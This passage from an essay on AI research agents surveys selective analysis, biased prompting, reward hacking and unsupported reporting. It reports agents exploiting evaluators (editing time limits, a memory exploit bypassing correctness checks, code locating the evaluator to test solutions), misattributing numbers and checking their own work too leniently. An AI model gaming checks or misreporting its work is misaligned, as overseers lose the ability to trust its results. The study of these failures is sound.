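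Sol, Sonnet and Opus adjusted nearly all of their significant findings for the number of tests they had run, which by their own count was typically more than 300. But none of the agents returned the adjusted p-value as the headline finding, and the opening of the written report gave it for only 7% to 25% of the significant findings, depending on the agent. Someone who read the whole report would learn that the evidence was weak, but scoring only the headline finding would reward a false positive.

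The agents' adjustments are also unreliable because they depend on which tests an agent happens to run and count. In 200 runs on a dataset with a scrambled treatment, Sol's count of tests ranged from 12 to 1,252. The count also omits tests the agent would have run if the data had looked different, the problem Gelman and Loken described in human researchers.

### Measuring selection by rerunning the agent

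Researchers can reset an AI agent and rerun it on slightly different data, which they can't do with a human analyst. Gunsilius and colleagues use this to measure how much an agent's choice of analysis depends on the results. They tried it on survey data from 410 fast-food restaurants that David Card and Alan Krueger used in 1994 to study a rise in New Jersey's minimum wage. When asked for the most statistically compelling finding, the agent, Luna, reported that the rise had increased employment by about three full-time workers per restaurant, with a p-value of 0.025.

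1. Draw many random subsamples of the restaurants and run Luna's finished analysis on each. Call a subsample favourable if its p-value is 0.025 or lower.
2. Reset Luna and give it each subsample with the original prompt.
3. Count how often it chooses the same analysis again. Call this share *a* for the favourable subsamples and *b* for the others.

The corrected p-value is:

corrected p = (p × a) ÷ (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

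If an agent chooses an analysis without regard to the results, it chooses that analysis equally often in favourable subsamples and in the others, and the p-value doesn't change. Luna chose the same analysis in 12.6% of the favourable subsamples and 7.2% of the others, which raises the p-value from 0.025 to 0.043. The result is still just significant at the 0.05 level, but allowing for the limited number of reruns, the adjusted p-value could be as high as 0.052.

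In the simulated trials, this correction cut Luna's rate of false findings from 98% to 5%. But it needs hundreds of reruns per finding and misses more real effects. When the programme raised employment by 6.2 percentage points, the corrected test detected an effect in about half of the trials, while a test of employment chosen in advance would have detected one in 79%. The method also assumes that the agent selects in much the same way on small samples as on the full data.

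The reruns also show why reviewing the finished analysis isn't enough. Luna chose each of the four common measures of employment in the restaurant data at least twice as often when it gave the most significant result. Yet AI reviewers judged up to 99.5% of Luna's analyses methodologically sound. They were probably right about most of them, because each measure is defensible and the problem is how Luna chose between them.

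Claude Sonnet 5.5 behaved much better on the same data. Its choice of analysis didn't depend on the results, and it declined to lead with the most compelling one because "picking the smallest p-value from about 30 looks would overstate the evidence." Sonnet mentioned Card and Krueger's paper in 19% of its sessions, but disguising the data made almost no difference, which suggests that its good behaviour didn't depend on recognising a famous dataset. However, the same model reported false findings in 74% of the simulated trials, so good behaviour on one task is weak evidence of good behaviour on another.

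### AI analysts with opinions

In a many-analysts study, independent teams test the same hypothesis on the same data. In one led by Nate Breznau, 73 teams tested whether immigration reduces public support for the welfare state. Their estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. A later analysis found that researchers' results tended to match their views on immigration.

Miao and colleagues repeated the exercise with agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Some prompts described the agent as favouring immigration and others as opposing it, but all asked for a rigorous analysis. Each agent fitted 100 models over ten rounds, then chose one to report. The gap between the two groups' average estimates was 72% as large as the gap between human researchers with opposing views. A smaller gap remained when Miao and colleagues scrambled the data so that immigration had no connection with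 attitudes to welfare. Prompts describing opposing views also led agents to different results on coffee and health, social media and teenagers' mental health, and gut bacteria and weight.

The logs show that the bias entered after the first round, in which the two groups got nearly identical results. The gap grew as the agents tried different models, and grew again when each agent picked its final result. In one case, an anti-immigration agent and a pro-immigration agent found almost the same small negative association. The anti-immigration agent treated it as evidence, while the pro-immigration agent suspected hidden differences between countries and added controls for them. Both responses are reasonable. Of all 160 reported analyses, 86% passed an AI review for major errors, and human experts passed a similar share of a smaller sample. Each analysis took about 15 minutes and cost about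 $1.68, so anyone with a preferred conclusion could afford to run dozens.

This weakness may already be disappearing. Gunsilius and colleagues reran the immigration experiment with the same prompts. Sonnet 4.6 agents again often reported results that matched their assigned views. Of the 18 anti-immigration agents, 13 found a significant negative effect, and 9 of the 19 pro-immigration agents found a significant positive one. No Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6 Luna agent reported a significant result that matched its assigned view.

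#### Verdicts that move without the estimates

Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, gave the same immigration question to Claude Code, running on Opus 4.7, and to Codex, running on GPT-5.5, with 20 runs each. Without any push in the prompt, Codex used as wide a range of methods as the human teams, Claude Code used a wider one, and both agents' estimates were mostly close to the human ones. By contrast, when Huang, Menkveld and Yu (2026), in *AI “Errors”*, had AI models repeat an experiment first run with 164 human teams, the distributions of results differed.

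Giving the agents an anti-immigration researcher's outlook changed their methods, but not their average estimates or their conclusions. But when Claude Code was explicitly told to look for findings that supported the hypothesis, it declared the hypothesis supported in 90% of runs, up from 10%, while the spread of its estimates hardly changed.

The biased prompt changed how Claude Code went from estimates to a verdict. An analyst might set a rule, for instance that the hypothesis counts as supported if at least four of six estimates are negative and significant. Under the biased prompt, Claude Code omitted such a rule rather than loosening it, so it could reach the requested conclusion from almost any set of results. An auditor who compared only the estimates would have found nothing wrong. The evidence comes from one dataset, and the instruction flipped the verdicts of only one of the two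 agents. Human analysts' conclusions also don't depend only on their test results. Among Breznau's 73 teams, the share of tests that supported the hypothesis explained only about a third of the variation in their written conclusions.

In a larger experiment, *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran nearly 5,000 analyses with four models from the Claude and Qwen families. The models tested whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players, whether AI assistance lengthens programming tasks, and whether people who watch more television news have more consistent political views. The five kinds of prompt ranged from describing the hypothesis as implausible to openly encouraging p-hacking. The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher with the p-hacking prompt than with the implausible one, depending on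 the dataset. Calling the hypothesis plausible instead of implausible had only a modest effect. Different models given the same prompt often disagreed on the referee and programming questions.

Bertran and colleagues also had an AI auditor read the full record of each run. It rejected 57% of the runs whose prompts encouraged p-hacking, compared with 23% of those with a neutral prompt. The audit provides a useful warning signal, but conclusions still shifted with the prompt among the runs that passed.

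### When a language model labels the data

Many studies now use an LLM to turn text into data, for example by marking which speeches are hostile. The model and prompt are then additional analysis choices. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligoric and Shah (2026) point out that researchers can adjust the prompt, the sampling settings or the output format until they get the result they want.

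Suppose 20% of the speeches from each of two parties are hostile, and an LLM correctly labels all of them. It also mislabels as hostile 5% of the first party's harmless speeches and 10% of the second party's, perhaps because the second party uses more sarcasm. The measured hostility rates will then be 24% and 28%. With 1,000 speeches per party, the difference is significant (p = 0.04), although the parties are equally hostile. More speeches would only make the false difference look more certain. Another LLM might mislabel more of the first party's speeches instead and reverse the conclusion.

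A discovery agent can try several labelling prompts in minutes, and each attempt looks like routine data preparation. Comparing the labels with a hand-labelled sample would expose labelling errors. Judging by their title, Thomas and colleagues want researchers to commit to an analysis before the labelling model exists, so that nobody can tune the prompt to that model.

### Deference or optimisation

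Two obvious explanations for selective analysis by agents are deference, where the agent gives users what they seem to want, and optimisation, where training or search has favoured whatever raises a score. A neutral prompt that hides the user's hopes should help if the cause is deference, but if it is optimisation, the developer has to change the score or the information available to the scoring step.

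In *Intelligence Without Integrity*, Allen and Peterson (2026) distinguish an LLM's intelligence, its capacity to reach correct conclusions, from its integrity, the stability of its conclusions when irrelevant cues change. The distinction is useful for thinking about deference because the user's hopes are an irrelevant cue. By this standard, Claude Code lacked integrity when an instruction reversed its verdicts but left its estimates unchanged, and so did the Sonnet 4.6 agents whose findings varied with their assigned politics. Optimisation explains Luo and colleagues' results better than deference does, because only the test scores differed between their two conditions, and the systems' choices followed the scores.

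Gunsilius and colleagues wrote a request to Luna in the voice of a researcher at a pro-immigration think tank, who asked it to lead with the most compelling finding. In 13 of 20 runs, Luna led with a result unwelcome to that side, that countries with more immigrants show less support for helping the unemployed. It led with the same result in 11 of 20 runs when the request came from the other side. In reruns, Luna was 2.4 times as likely to choose this analysis when the result was significant, so it was following significance and ignoring the client's politics. This seems to count against deference, but the client had asked for something compelling, so Luna may have deferred to the literal request. Another possibility is that earlier training had rewarded answers that people found impressive, in which case deference is itself a product of optimisation.

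Separating deference to the user from optimisation of the training score would require an experiment that varies the user's wishes and the score independently. Researchers could train copies of one model on simulated studies, rewarding some copies for significant results and others for correct ones, whether positive or null. They would then give every copy new data with no real effect, and prompts in which the user hopes for an effect, hopes for none, or expresses no preference. The prompts could not mention the score, because that would turn it into another request. If deference is the main cause, the rate of false findings should follow the user's hopes in all the copies and be low when the user expresses no preference. If optimisation is the main cause, the copies rewarded for significance should keep producing false findings even when the user hopes for a null result. None of the experiments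 described here trained an agent this way, so they show that agents select results but not how much a reward for discovery would add to that selection.

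## Manipulated scores and fabricated research records

Evaluation exploits and unsupported reports are more serious failures than reporting only the best analysis, which the agent did at least run. An evaluation exploit is a form of reward hacking in which the agent takes advantage of how the evaluation works. An unsupported report is a paper that describes work or gives numbers that the agent's code, logs and result files don't back up. People often call this fabrication, but that word implies that the agent made something up, which is only one possible cause.

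Suppose an agent has to speed up a program without changing its output. If it alters the timer so that every run seems to take a millisecond, that is an evaluation exploit. If it times the program three times but writes that it averaged ten runs, its report is unsupported. If it tests ten inputs and presents only the one with the largest speed-up, the number is correct for that input, but the analysis is selective. If the new program gives wrong answers in rare cases that the tests didn't cover, that is an honest error, as long as the paper describes the tests accurately.

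Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* that unsupported reports are hard to spot because one agent usually produces both the result and the evidence for it. In a human laboratory, a false number in a paper may contradict a colleague's notebook. An agent writes the text, tables, plots and often the checking script, so these can all agree and still be wrong, and a reader who has only the paper has nothing independent to compare it with.

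### Two early cases

The AI Scientist paper (2024) reports that when some experiments exceeded their time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. This broke a rule but didn't fake a result, since a longer experiment can still be sound. It would matter in a comparison where every method is supposed to get the same amount of time. The paper recommends running the system in an isolated environment with restricted internet access and storage. It also reports that one of the system's manuscripts named the wrong graphics chips for its experiments, although the system had no way of knowing which chips it had used.

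In February 2025 Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which combined LLMs with evolutionary search to write faster kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips. The company reported that some common operations ran 10 to 100 times faster. Outside programmers soon tested the published kernels and found that one reported as about 150 times faster was about three times slower than the standard code. Sakana acknowledged that the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code, which let some kernels avoid the check that their answers were correct. It then tightened the evaluation and began revising its paper. The correction came quickly because anyone with the right chip could run the kernels, whereas a false claim about a new material would probably have lasted much longer.

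### Exploits in recent systems

Automated searches still find exploits of this kind, much as ether0 found loopholes in its chemistry checks. In *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery*, Sakarvadia, Ciccone and Raffel (2026) asked LLMs for an algorithm that moves data between cloud providers cheaply, scored as 1 ÷ (1 + cost in dollars). Genuine algorithms reached about 0.01, a cost of $99. Some programs by Gemini 3.5 Flash scored above 0.015, which would mean a cost below $66. One of these programs searched the list of currently running functions for the evaluator's code, so that it could test many solutions on the evaluator and keep the best. The program was supposed to plan transfers from the information provided, and it would be of little use without the evaluator.

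Sakarvadia and colleagues found the exploit by reading the programs, and then discarded everything that scored above 0.015. This was reasonable in a study comparing search methods. In a search for real discoveries, the same filter would also discard a breakthrough and keep any exploit that raised the score only a little.

Agents may still find something to exploit when they receive no score. Station is an environment in which several agents choose their own research directions, run experiments and publish papers in a shared archive. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) used it for open-ended questions. The agents received no score on these questions, but an automated reviewer still decided which papers entered the archive. A prompt that asks Station's agents to reflect on their work states that reward hacking has "often been observed" there. Its examples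 include publishing trivial or flawed papers to appear productive, writing endless diagnostic tools, and using a bad argument to declare a problem impossible so that the work seems finished.

This prompt is evidence that the developers ran into the problem, but it doesn't show how common the problem is. Station draws one of eleven reflection prompts every 50 time steps, and an ordinary agent stays for at most 150 steps. If all the prompts are equally likely, at most about a quarter of ordinary agents will see this one.

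Huang and colleagues measured how often agents exploit an evaluation when nobody suggests it. They gave 17 language models 38 tasks, each with a score to reach, and had an LLM read the full record of each run. The models exploited the evaluation in 30.5% of runs on open-ended research tasks and in 2.9% of runs on narrow tasks that required specific working software. Open-ended tasks often leave part of the evaluation to the agent. In one, every model that took part built its own test and graded itself. That task alone could account for about 5 of the 30.5 percentage points, so the rate depends heavily on which tasks the researchers chose. The tenfold gap is still concerning because people most want agents to work on their own in research that has no fixed test.

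### Fifteen open problems

A high rate of exploits doesn't show how often an agent's paper misdescribes its work. The largest test of such misdescription is *Into the Unknown*, a benchmark in which Lee and colleagues had nine agents write follow-ups to 15 scientific papers. The problems came from fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science, and agents could do all the work in code. About half the problems had no single number to improve. One was to find how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output fails.

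Each agent received the original paper with its code and data, and could use the internet without a time limit. The instructions listed every grading condition, including that each number in the agent's paper must trace back to the logs. When an agent stopped, the researchers restarted it and asked it to review its own work, for up to five rounds.

To pass, a paper had to be honest, be complete, and meet the scientist's success conditions. Of the 135 papers, 21 passed on honesty, and only one of those, by GPT-6 Astra, was also complete. Most papers lacked required files, such as a dated plan written before the evaluation. No paper met all the success conditions.

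Of the 114 papers that failed the integrity check, 90 didn't match their own code, 85 gave numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence, and 68 reported work that the agent hadn't completed. Many papers had more than one of these faults. Blatant cheating was rare. Only two papers presented hard-coded results as if the agent had computed them, although in 23 the agent used held-out data during development.

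| Agent | Integrity items passed | Papers passing every item | Papers passing at least 90% of items |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 98% | 11 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90% | 4 of 15 | 9 of 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89% | 6 of 15 | 9 of 15 |
| Each of the other six | 54% to 67% | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

The other six were Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5, Claude Opus 4.8, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. Requiring agents to pass every item makes them look further apart than they are. Each paper had about 18 items, so an agent with an independent 90% chance of passing each one would pass them all 15% of the time. But the gap between passing 60% and 98% of items is still large, and it suggests that unsupported reports are not inevitable. Claude Opus 5 passed 60% of the items and its successor, Opus 5.5, passed 90%.

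Lee and colleagues also read the records of 64 randomly chosen runs, and in 58 of them the agent had checked its own work too leniently. Claude Fable 5, for instance, planned to test four methods at two problem sizes, but its launch script left out all four at the smaller size. The agent then wrote a program to check that every experiment had finished, but based it on the launch script instead of the plan, so the program reported 41 of 41 experiments complete. The agent trusted this result in later reviews, and the four missing experiments never ran.

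In 34 of the 64 runs, the agent noticed that it hadn't met a requirement but didn't go back to fix it. GPT-5.6 Sol found that its method missed the scientist's target for data efficiency and did worse than the old method on three further materials. It had already made substantial attempts to improve the method, and it reported the shortfall honestly in its paper. A reward based only on the scientist's targets would score this paper no higher than one that hid the problem, and might well score it lower.

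### How far to trust the judge

GPT-6 Astra was both an author and the judge, and it graded each paper four times. An item passed only if at least three of the four gradings passed it. In a test on 52 papers, all four gradings gave the same integrity verdict 87% of the time. The judge also agreed with the scientists on all 41 points they made about whether papers had met their goals. But Lee and colleagues had broken the scientists' answers down into criticisms, so this comparison mainly shows that the judge flags problems experts see, and gives little indication of how often it flags sound work. The scientists also weren't asked whether the papers matched the logs, which is what the integrity check tests.

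In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) had a second judge, Claude Opus 5.5, grade 30 of the papers with the same instructions and grading code. It passed 12 on integrity, whereas GPT-6 Astra had passed 6, and the two disagreed on 8 papers. The share of papers that fail therefore depends a good deal on the judge.

Each judge might favour models from its own company. Claude was more lenient than GPT-6 Astra towards every company's agents. The gap in percentage points was largest for Anthropic's agents, which failed 16.7% of items under GPT-6 Astra and 8.1% under Claude. For OpenAI's agents the rate fell from 3.5% to 1.3%, a larger relative drop. These differences between companies could easily be chance in a sample this small. Both judges rated the OpenAI agents' papers the cleanest by a wide margin, so favouritism by GPT-6 Astra is unlikely to explain their lead. Some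 of the lead may come from the software around the models, because a check that the work was complete more often failed to run for some of the Claude agents.

### Numbers from the wrong experiment

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also checked 256 numbers from 18 papers by hand to find out where the unsupported ones came from. Of these numbers, 211 were reported results, and the agent's files supported 158 of them but not the other 53. Six of those 53 appeared nowhere in the files, while 47 appeared there as the result of a different experiment, measure or run. After adjusting for how they had sampled the numbers, they estimated that about four in five unsupported numbers were misattributed in this way.

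One paper credited its new method with a fidelity (a measure of accuracy) of 0.9992 that belonged to the method it was meant to beat. Another reported a standard deviation as an average error. Others presented the result of a single run as the average of several. These errors look more like careless copying than invention, and the team concludes that misattribution is a major failure and that numbers without any source are a minority.

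The four-in-five estimate is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because an agent's files contain so many values that an invented number can easily match one by chance. Alfaqeeh and colleagues took numbers from the papers, changed their last digits to make them wrong, and searched the files for the altered numbers. About 88% matched something. An invented number would therefore usually have counted as misattributed, and the 47 out of 53 (89%) is about what invention alone would produce. Some of the matches look like coincidences. For example, the only match for a reported overhead of 1.57 times was a timer reading of 1.57 seconds.

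The recognisable patterns of error are better evidence of misattribution, since an agent might copy a baseline's score by mistake. They show that an unsupported number isn't necessarily invented, but they don't show how many were. Misattribution also doesn't explain false claims about how the work was done, which can appear even in a paper whose results are all real. One paper reported ten repetitions when the agent had run nine, and another reported 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320.

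A reward that only checked whether each number appears in the agent's files would accept nearly all of these errors. It would also have to check that the number belongs to the experiment the paper describes. Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a conservative program for this, which compares the words around a number with the labels in the result files. It confirmed 76% of the numbers in GPT-6 Astra's papers and 63% in GPT-5.6 Sol's, but only 14% in Claude Opus 5.5's, about the same as for the weaker agents. The program misses most of the numbers that people can trace, so the other 86% in Opus 5.5's papers are not necessarily wrong. But the LLM judge had used only two or three items per paper to check whether numbers could be traced, and Opus 5.5 may have been careful mainly with its headline results.

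### Does intent matter?

The AI CUDA Engineer used an evolutionary search, which keeps whatever scores well. The remedy was to fix the evaluation, and that did not require deciding whether the system meant to cheat. Intent seems to matter more when a paper contains a false statement, because people treat a lie very differently from a mistake.

If an agent's paper reports an error rate of 3.1% and that number appears nowhere in the agent's files, the agent may have invented it, confused the experiment with an earlier one whose files it had overwritten, or computed it correctly while writing and never saved the output. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found six such missing numbers but could not classify any as fabricated, because some came from earlier literature and others were probably calculations that the agent hadn't saved.

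Confusion is a realistic explanation, at least for older models. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* describes four research projects by agents built on Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Code. Over long tasks, the agents forgot earlier decisions and settings, and ran baselines with settings that differed from the plan. They also described obviously broken results, such as an error of exactly zero, as a successful test of the hypothesis. This suggests confusion because an agent trying to deceive would probably have chosen a more believable number.

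The safest reward policy is to give no credit for the 3.1% in any of these cases. An agent then gains nothing by inventing a number, and one that lost its record can earn the credit by rerunning the experiment. A special penalty for deceit would require the developer to work out why the number is missing, and the files look the same whichever explanation is true. The penalty would also create a new proxy, because an agent could avoid it by appearing confused. Withholding credit works only if the agent can't write a false log to match its false number, so the records need to be outside its control.

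Intent matters more for deciding what else to fix. Software that saves every output and copies results straight into the paper would prevent lost records and most misattribution. It would do less against an agent that had learned to deceive, which might move on to claims that nobody checks. One way to tell confusion from deception is to count how many of the 47 misattributed numbers made the agent's own method look better. Confusion should help and hurt the method about equally often. It would produce 35 or more flattering errors less than once in a thousand times, so chance would be a poor explanation for a count that high.

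Even if most of the errors in an agent's papers made its results look better, that wouldn't prove deceit. An agent that rechecks disappointing numbers but accepts pleasing ones will produce the same pattern. Many human scientists have this habit without meaning to mislead anyone, and a reward for good results would strengthen it.

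## Reviewers' judgments as a reward

Many claims have no automatic check, so developers turn to a human or AI reviewer, who reads the agent's report and judges whether it is sound, new and important. A replication instead tests the claim itself, usually with new data. Suppose an agent reports that a catalyst doubles the speed of a reaction. A reviewer can notice that the paper lacks a control experiment, while a replicator runs the reaction and times it. If the agent described a good experiment but invented the measurements, the reviewer may well approve the paper, but the replicator will probably find that the catalyst doesn't work.

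Rewarding agents for receiving good reviews is attractive because a review takes less time than a replication, and reviewers can judge whether a result matters, which no proof checker or test suite can measure. Reviewers can also assess any written claim, including claims that nothing else can settle.

Review is a fast reward only if the reviewer is a machine. In 2021, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had more than 8,000 reviewers and still took four months to review its submissions. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes agents that within weeks wrote so many notes, drafts and proofs that the researchers expected a full review to take months. By contrast, a journal that AI agents founded and ran in 2026 handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65, or less than four cents each, according to Maier. Any review that serves as a training reward will therefore be mostly automated. Human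 review still matters because developers build automated reviewers to imitate it.

### How often two committees agree

In 2014 the chairs of NeurIPS sent a tenth of the submissions to two independent committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that the committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers, and that each rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. The 2021 chairs repeated the experiment with 882 papers. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the committees disagreed on 23.0% of the papers, compared with the 35.1% expected from random decisions with the same acceptance rate. One committee rejected 50.6% of the papers the other accepted.

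The two committees agreed least on which papers were best. They picked 29 and 25 papers to highlight as talks or "spotlights", and only three were on both lists. A reward given only for an agent's most acclaimed papers would therefore depend largely on chance.

Some of this disagreement is harmless. When the chairs asked the people who had handled the split papers, 48% of the answers were that the paper was borderline. But in other cases one committee had found a serious problem that the other had missed, such as an incorrect proof. The review form even had a confidence level for reviewers who hadn't carefully checked the mathematics.

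Random disagreement among reviewers would mostly slow an agent's learning, since it averages out over thousands of papers. Systematic errors are worse because an agent can learn them. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of two committees that both accept the papers with the most references. The committees would agree perfectly, but an agent rewarded by either would learn to pad its bibliography.

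To test whether reviewers recognise importance, Cortes and Lawrence checked how often other researchers had cited the 2014 papers after seven years. Among the accepted papers, the correlation between review scores and (log-transformed) citations was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. Among the rejected papers, many of which had appeared elsewhere, higher scores went with more citations. Cortes and Lawrence conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers and bad at identifying good ones. Any correlation is harder to see among the accepted papers because they all had fairly high scores, and citations are a crude measure of importance. Still, a reviewer's score looks more useful for discarding an agent's worst papers than for ranking its best.

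### What reviewers miss and what they favour

Several journals have tested their reviewers by planting errors in manuscripts. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (2008), Schroter, Black and colleagues sent three papers, each with nine major errors in its methods, to 607 reviewers for the medical journal BMJ. The reviewers found an average of 2.58 errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Some reviewers took a short training course between papers, which made little difference.

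These counts may understate what reviewers notice, because one fatal flaw is enough to reject a paper and a reviewer who finds one may stop there. Times Higher Education printed a letter from a reviewer in a similar BMJ test who had listed three fatal flaws, called the paper unpublishable and offered to look for more. But stopping early can't be the whole explanation for the missed flaws, because in Schroter and colleagues' trial fewer than 40% of the reviewers who did not reject a paper had noticed that its randomisation was biased.

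A checklist seems to help reviewers more than a course does. In *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, researchers who had never reviewed a clinical trial used an online tool that listed what a trial report must contain. They judged an average of 6.39 of nine items correctly, compared with 5.03 for the journals' usual reviewers. This task is easier than finding errors, because reviewers mainly check whether the report is complete.

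Reviewers also prefer positive results, even when the research is otherwise identical. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010) summarises a trial in which 210 reviewers for two orthopaedics journals got one of two versions of a made-up paper, which differed only in whether the treatment had worked. About 97% of those who got the positive version recommended publishing it, compared with 80% of those who got the other. Reviewers of the positive version also found about half as many of the planted errors and gave higher marks to the methods section, which was identical in both versions.

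*The Null Result Penalty* (Chopra, 2023) describes a similar experiment, in which about 500 economists thought a study was 14.1 percentage points less likely to be published if its result was null. They also rated the study's quality lower when the result was null, although the sample size and precision were the same. The penalty grew by 6.3 points when the economists learned that experts had predicted a large effect. This is backwards, because readers learn the most from a null result when experts expected something else. The penalty was about as large among journal editors as among PhD students.

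Evidence from real submissions is weaker. *Publication bias in editorial decision making* found that positive papers had 1.30 times the odds of publication after the researchers adjusted for quality, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.87 to 1.96, which is consistent with either no bias or a substantial one.

Studies disagree on whether reviewers penalize novelty. In a 2016 study led by Kevin Boudreau, 142 researchers scored proposals for medical research and marked down the most novel ones. Misha Teplitskiy and colleagues (2022) found the opposite at 49 journals, where manuscripts that cited unusual combinations of journals were more likely to be accepted. Reviewers may be warier of novelty in a proposal than in a finished paper.

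An automated reviewer trained on human verdicts could easily learn the human preference for positive results. An agent trained to score well with that reviewer would then have an incentive to p-hack, even though nobody had written that incentive into the reward.

### Automated reviewers

The reviewer built for The AI Scientist in 2024 prompts GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time, to review the text of a paper using the NeurIPS reviewing guidelines. The model returns strengths, weaknesses, scores for qualities such as soundness and contribution, an overall score from 1 to 10, and a decision. It revises each review several times, then combines five reviews of the paper in the role of a senior reviewer.

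The automated reviewer's developers tested it on 500 papers submitted to ICLR in 2022. It scored 65% on balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of accepted papers it accepted and the share of rejected papers it rejected. The developers estimated a score of 66% for human reviewers, based on how well the two NeurIPS committees of 2021 had predicted each other's decisions.

Despite the near tie, the automated reviewer and human committees make different errors, which matters for rewards. The automated reviewer accepted 31% of the papers that the conference had rejected, compared with 17% for a human committee, but made up for this by rejecting fewer of the accepted ones. If only 5% of an agent's papers deserve acceptance, about 9% of the papers that pass the automated reviewer would deserve it, compared with about 13% of those that pass a human committee.

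GPT-4o may also have seen the ICLR decisions during training. A more basic limitation is that the test measured agreement with a committee, and nobody checked whether the papers' claims were true.

Developers already rely on AI reviewers to judge agents' research. Du and Chung describe how Station's automated reviewer, which follows instructions modelled on NeurIPS workshop guidelines, decides what enters the archive that later agents build on. In *Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins*, the agents' work ended with a review by fresh AI reviewers that saw only the manuscript, not the code or raw data. Starting fresh prevents earlier exchanges from swaying the reviewers, but without the code or data they can't check the measurements.

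#### Fabricated and rewritten papers

In *BadScientist* (2025), Fengqing Jiang and colleagues had an AI agent write papers about experiments that were never run. LLM reviewers gave many of these papers scores high enough for acceptance, sometimes in the same review that questioned the paper's integrity. When asked to detect fabrication, the reviewers did barely better than chance. Newer models may do better, but they would still lack the logs and code that Luo and colleagues' auditor needed. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) likewise found that AI auditors' accuracy depended on how well the research system had recorded its work.

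Honest papers also get better scores if an LLM polishes them. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) had language models rewrite 60 conference papers, and AI reviewers' scores rose by an average of 0.45 points. Scores rose with almost every combination of prompt, rewriter and reviewer. Some of the edits were substantive, so part of the increase may be deserved. But rewriting takes far less work than a new experiment, so an agent rewarded by such a reviewer would do a lot of it.

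#### Accepted AI-written papers

AI-written papers have now passed human review several times. The best-known case is The AI Scientist-v2's workshop paper. In 2025 the company Intology announced that a paper by its system Zochi had been accepted to the main conference of ACL, a leading venue for language research, though people had made the figures and tidied the text. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen et al., 2025) describes the first conference with AI agents as the primary authors and reviewers. One paper accepted at the conference came from the project that produced *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* and had passed both AI and human review.

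An acceptance shows that a system can write a paper that reviewers in the field find competent and interesting, which no system could do a few years ago. It doesn't show that the paper's claim is true. The reviewers of The AI Scientist-v2's paper, for example, had no way to see that its test data overlapped with its training data.

An acceptance also doesn't show how often the system succeeds. The Agents4Science paper came from one of four ideas the team tried, and the other three failed. Luck can also contribute to an acceptance. In the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, a paper that one committee rejected had a 14.9% chance of being accepted by the other. If an agent submits five different papers of that kind, it has about a 55% chance of getting at least one accepted.

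Reporting every run removes the selection. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) does this for a system that chose its own questions and completed five papers in five runs. AI reviewers put the papers at or near workshop level. That rate is impressive, but the verdict has the same weakness as before, because the reviewers read only the papers. Lee and colleagues' agents also produced papers that looked right, but most failed when a judge compared them with the evidence.

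Another option is to use better-informed human reviewers. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* gives an agent the central question of an unpublished paper and has the paper's authors grade the result. These graders have spent months on the question, so they know where a plausible answer is likely to go wrong. But there are too few of them to provide the reward for training an agent.

### Overoptimisation

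A judge that does well on existing papers can fail as a reward, because nobody wrote those papers to score well with it. Overoptimisation occurs when an agent keeps improving its score from a judge while the true quality of its work stalls or falls. Early in training, many of the changes that raise the score are real improvements. As these run out, more of the gain comes from the judge's mistakes. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that this can happen when a developer trains a model, picks the best of many outputs, or tunes a prompt. Yang and Shi's harness, an example of prompt tuning, raised an LLM judge's ratings while the share of true claims collapsed.

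In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) measured the effect on grade-school mathematics, where the right answers are known. A small open model, Qwen3-4B, answered each question several times and judged its own answers without seeing the solution. Training then made the answers it had approved more likely. After two rounds, the judge's pass rate had risen from 72% to 94%, while the share of correct answers went from 21% to 20%.

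The pass rate has two parts:

pass rate = accuracy × share of right answers approved + (1 − accuracy) × share of wrong answers approved

Before training, the model already approved about 96% of right answers, so nearly all the increase came from wrong answers. Its approval rate for those rose from 65% to 91%. The chance that an approved answer was right fell from about 28% to 21%, so the model's judgments became less informative as its scores improved.

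Zhou had deliberately kept accuracy low by making the model answer without reasoning first. When the model could reason, it got about 84% right, and the gap between pass rate and accuracy after training was only about 9 points. The gap cannot exceed the share of wrong answers, so it can be largest on problems where most attempts fail. This is a concern for discovery agents because people most want to use them on such problems. It also undercuts the argument that review works where no other verifier exists, since those are the problems where a wrong answer can most easily win a judge's approval.

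Selecting outputs by a judge's ratings can inflate the judge's pass rate even without training. Zhou also had a model write 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and kept the one the judge rated highest. Compared with judging a single program per problem, this widened the gap between the judge's pass rate and the true pass rate from 20 to 59 percentage points, while the share of programs that worked rose only from 27% to 29%.

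#### More judges, or a judge that answers first

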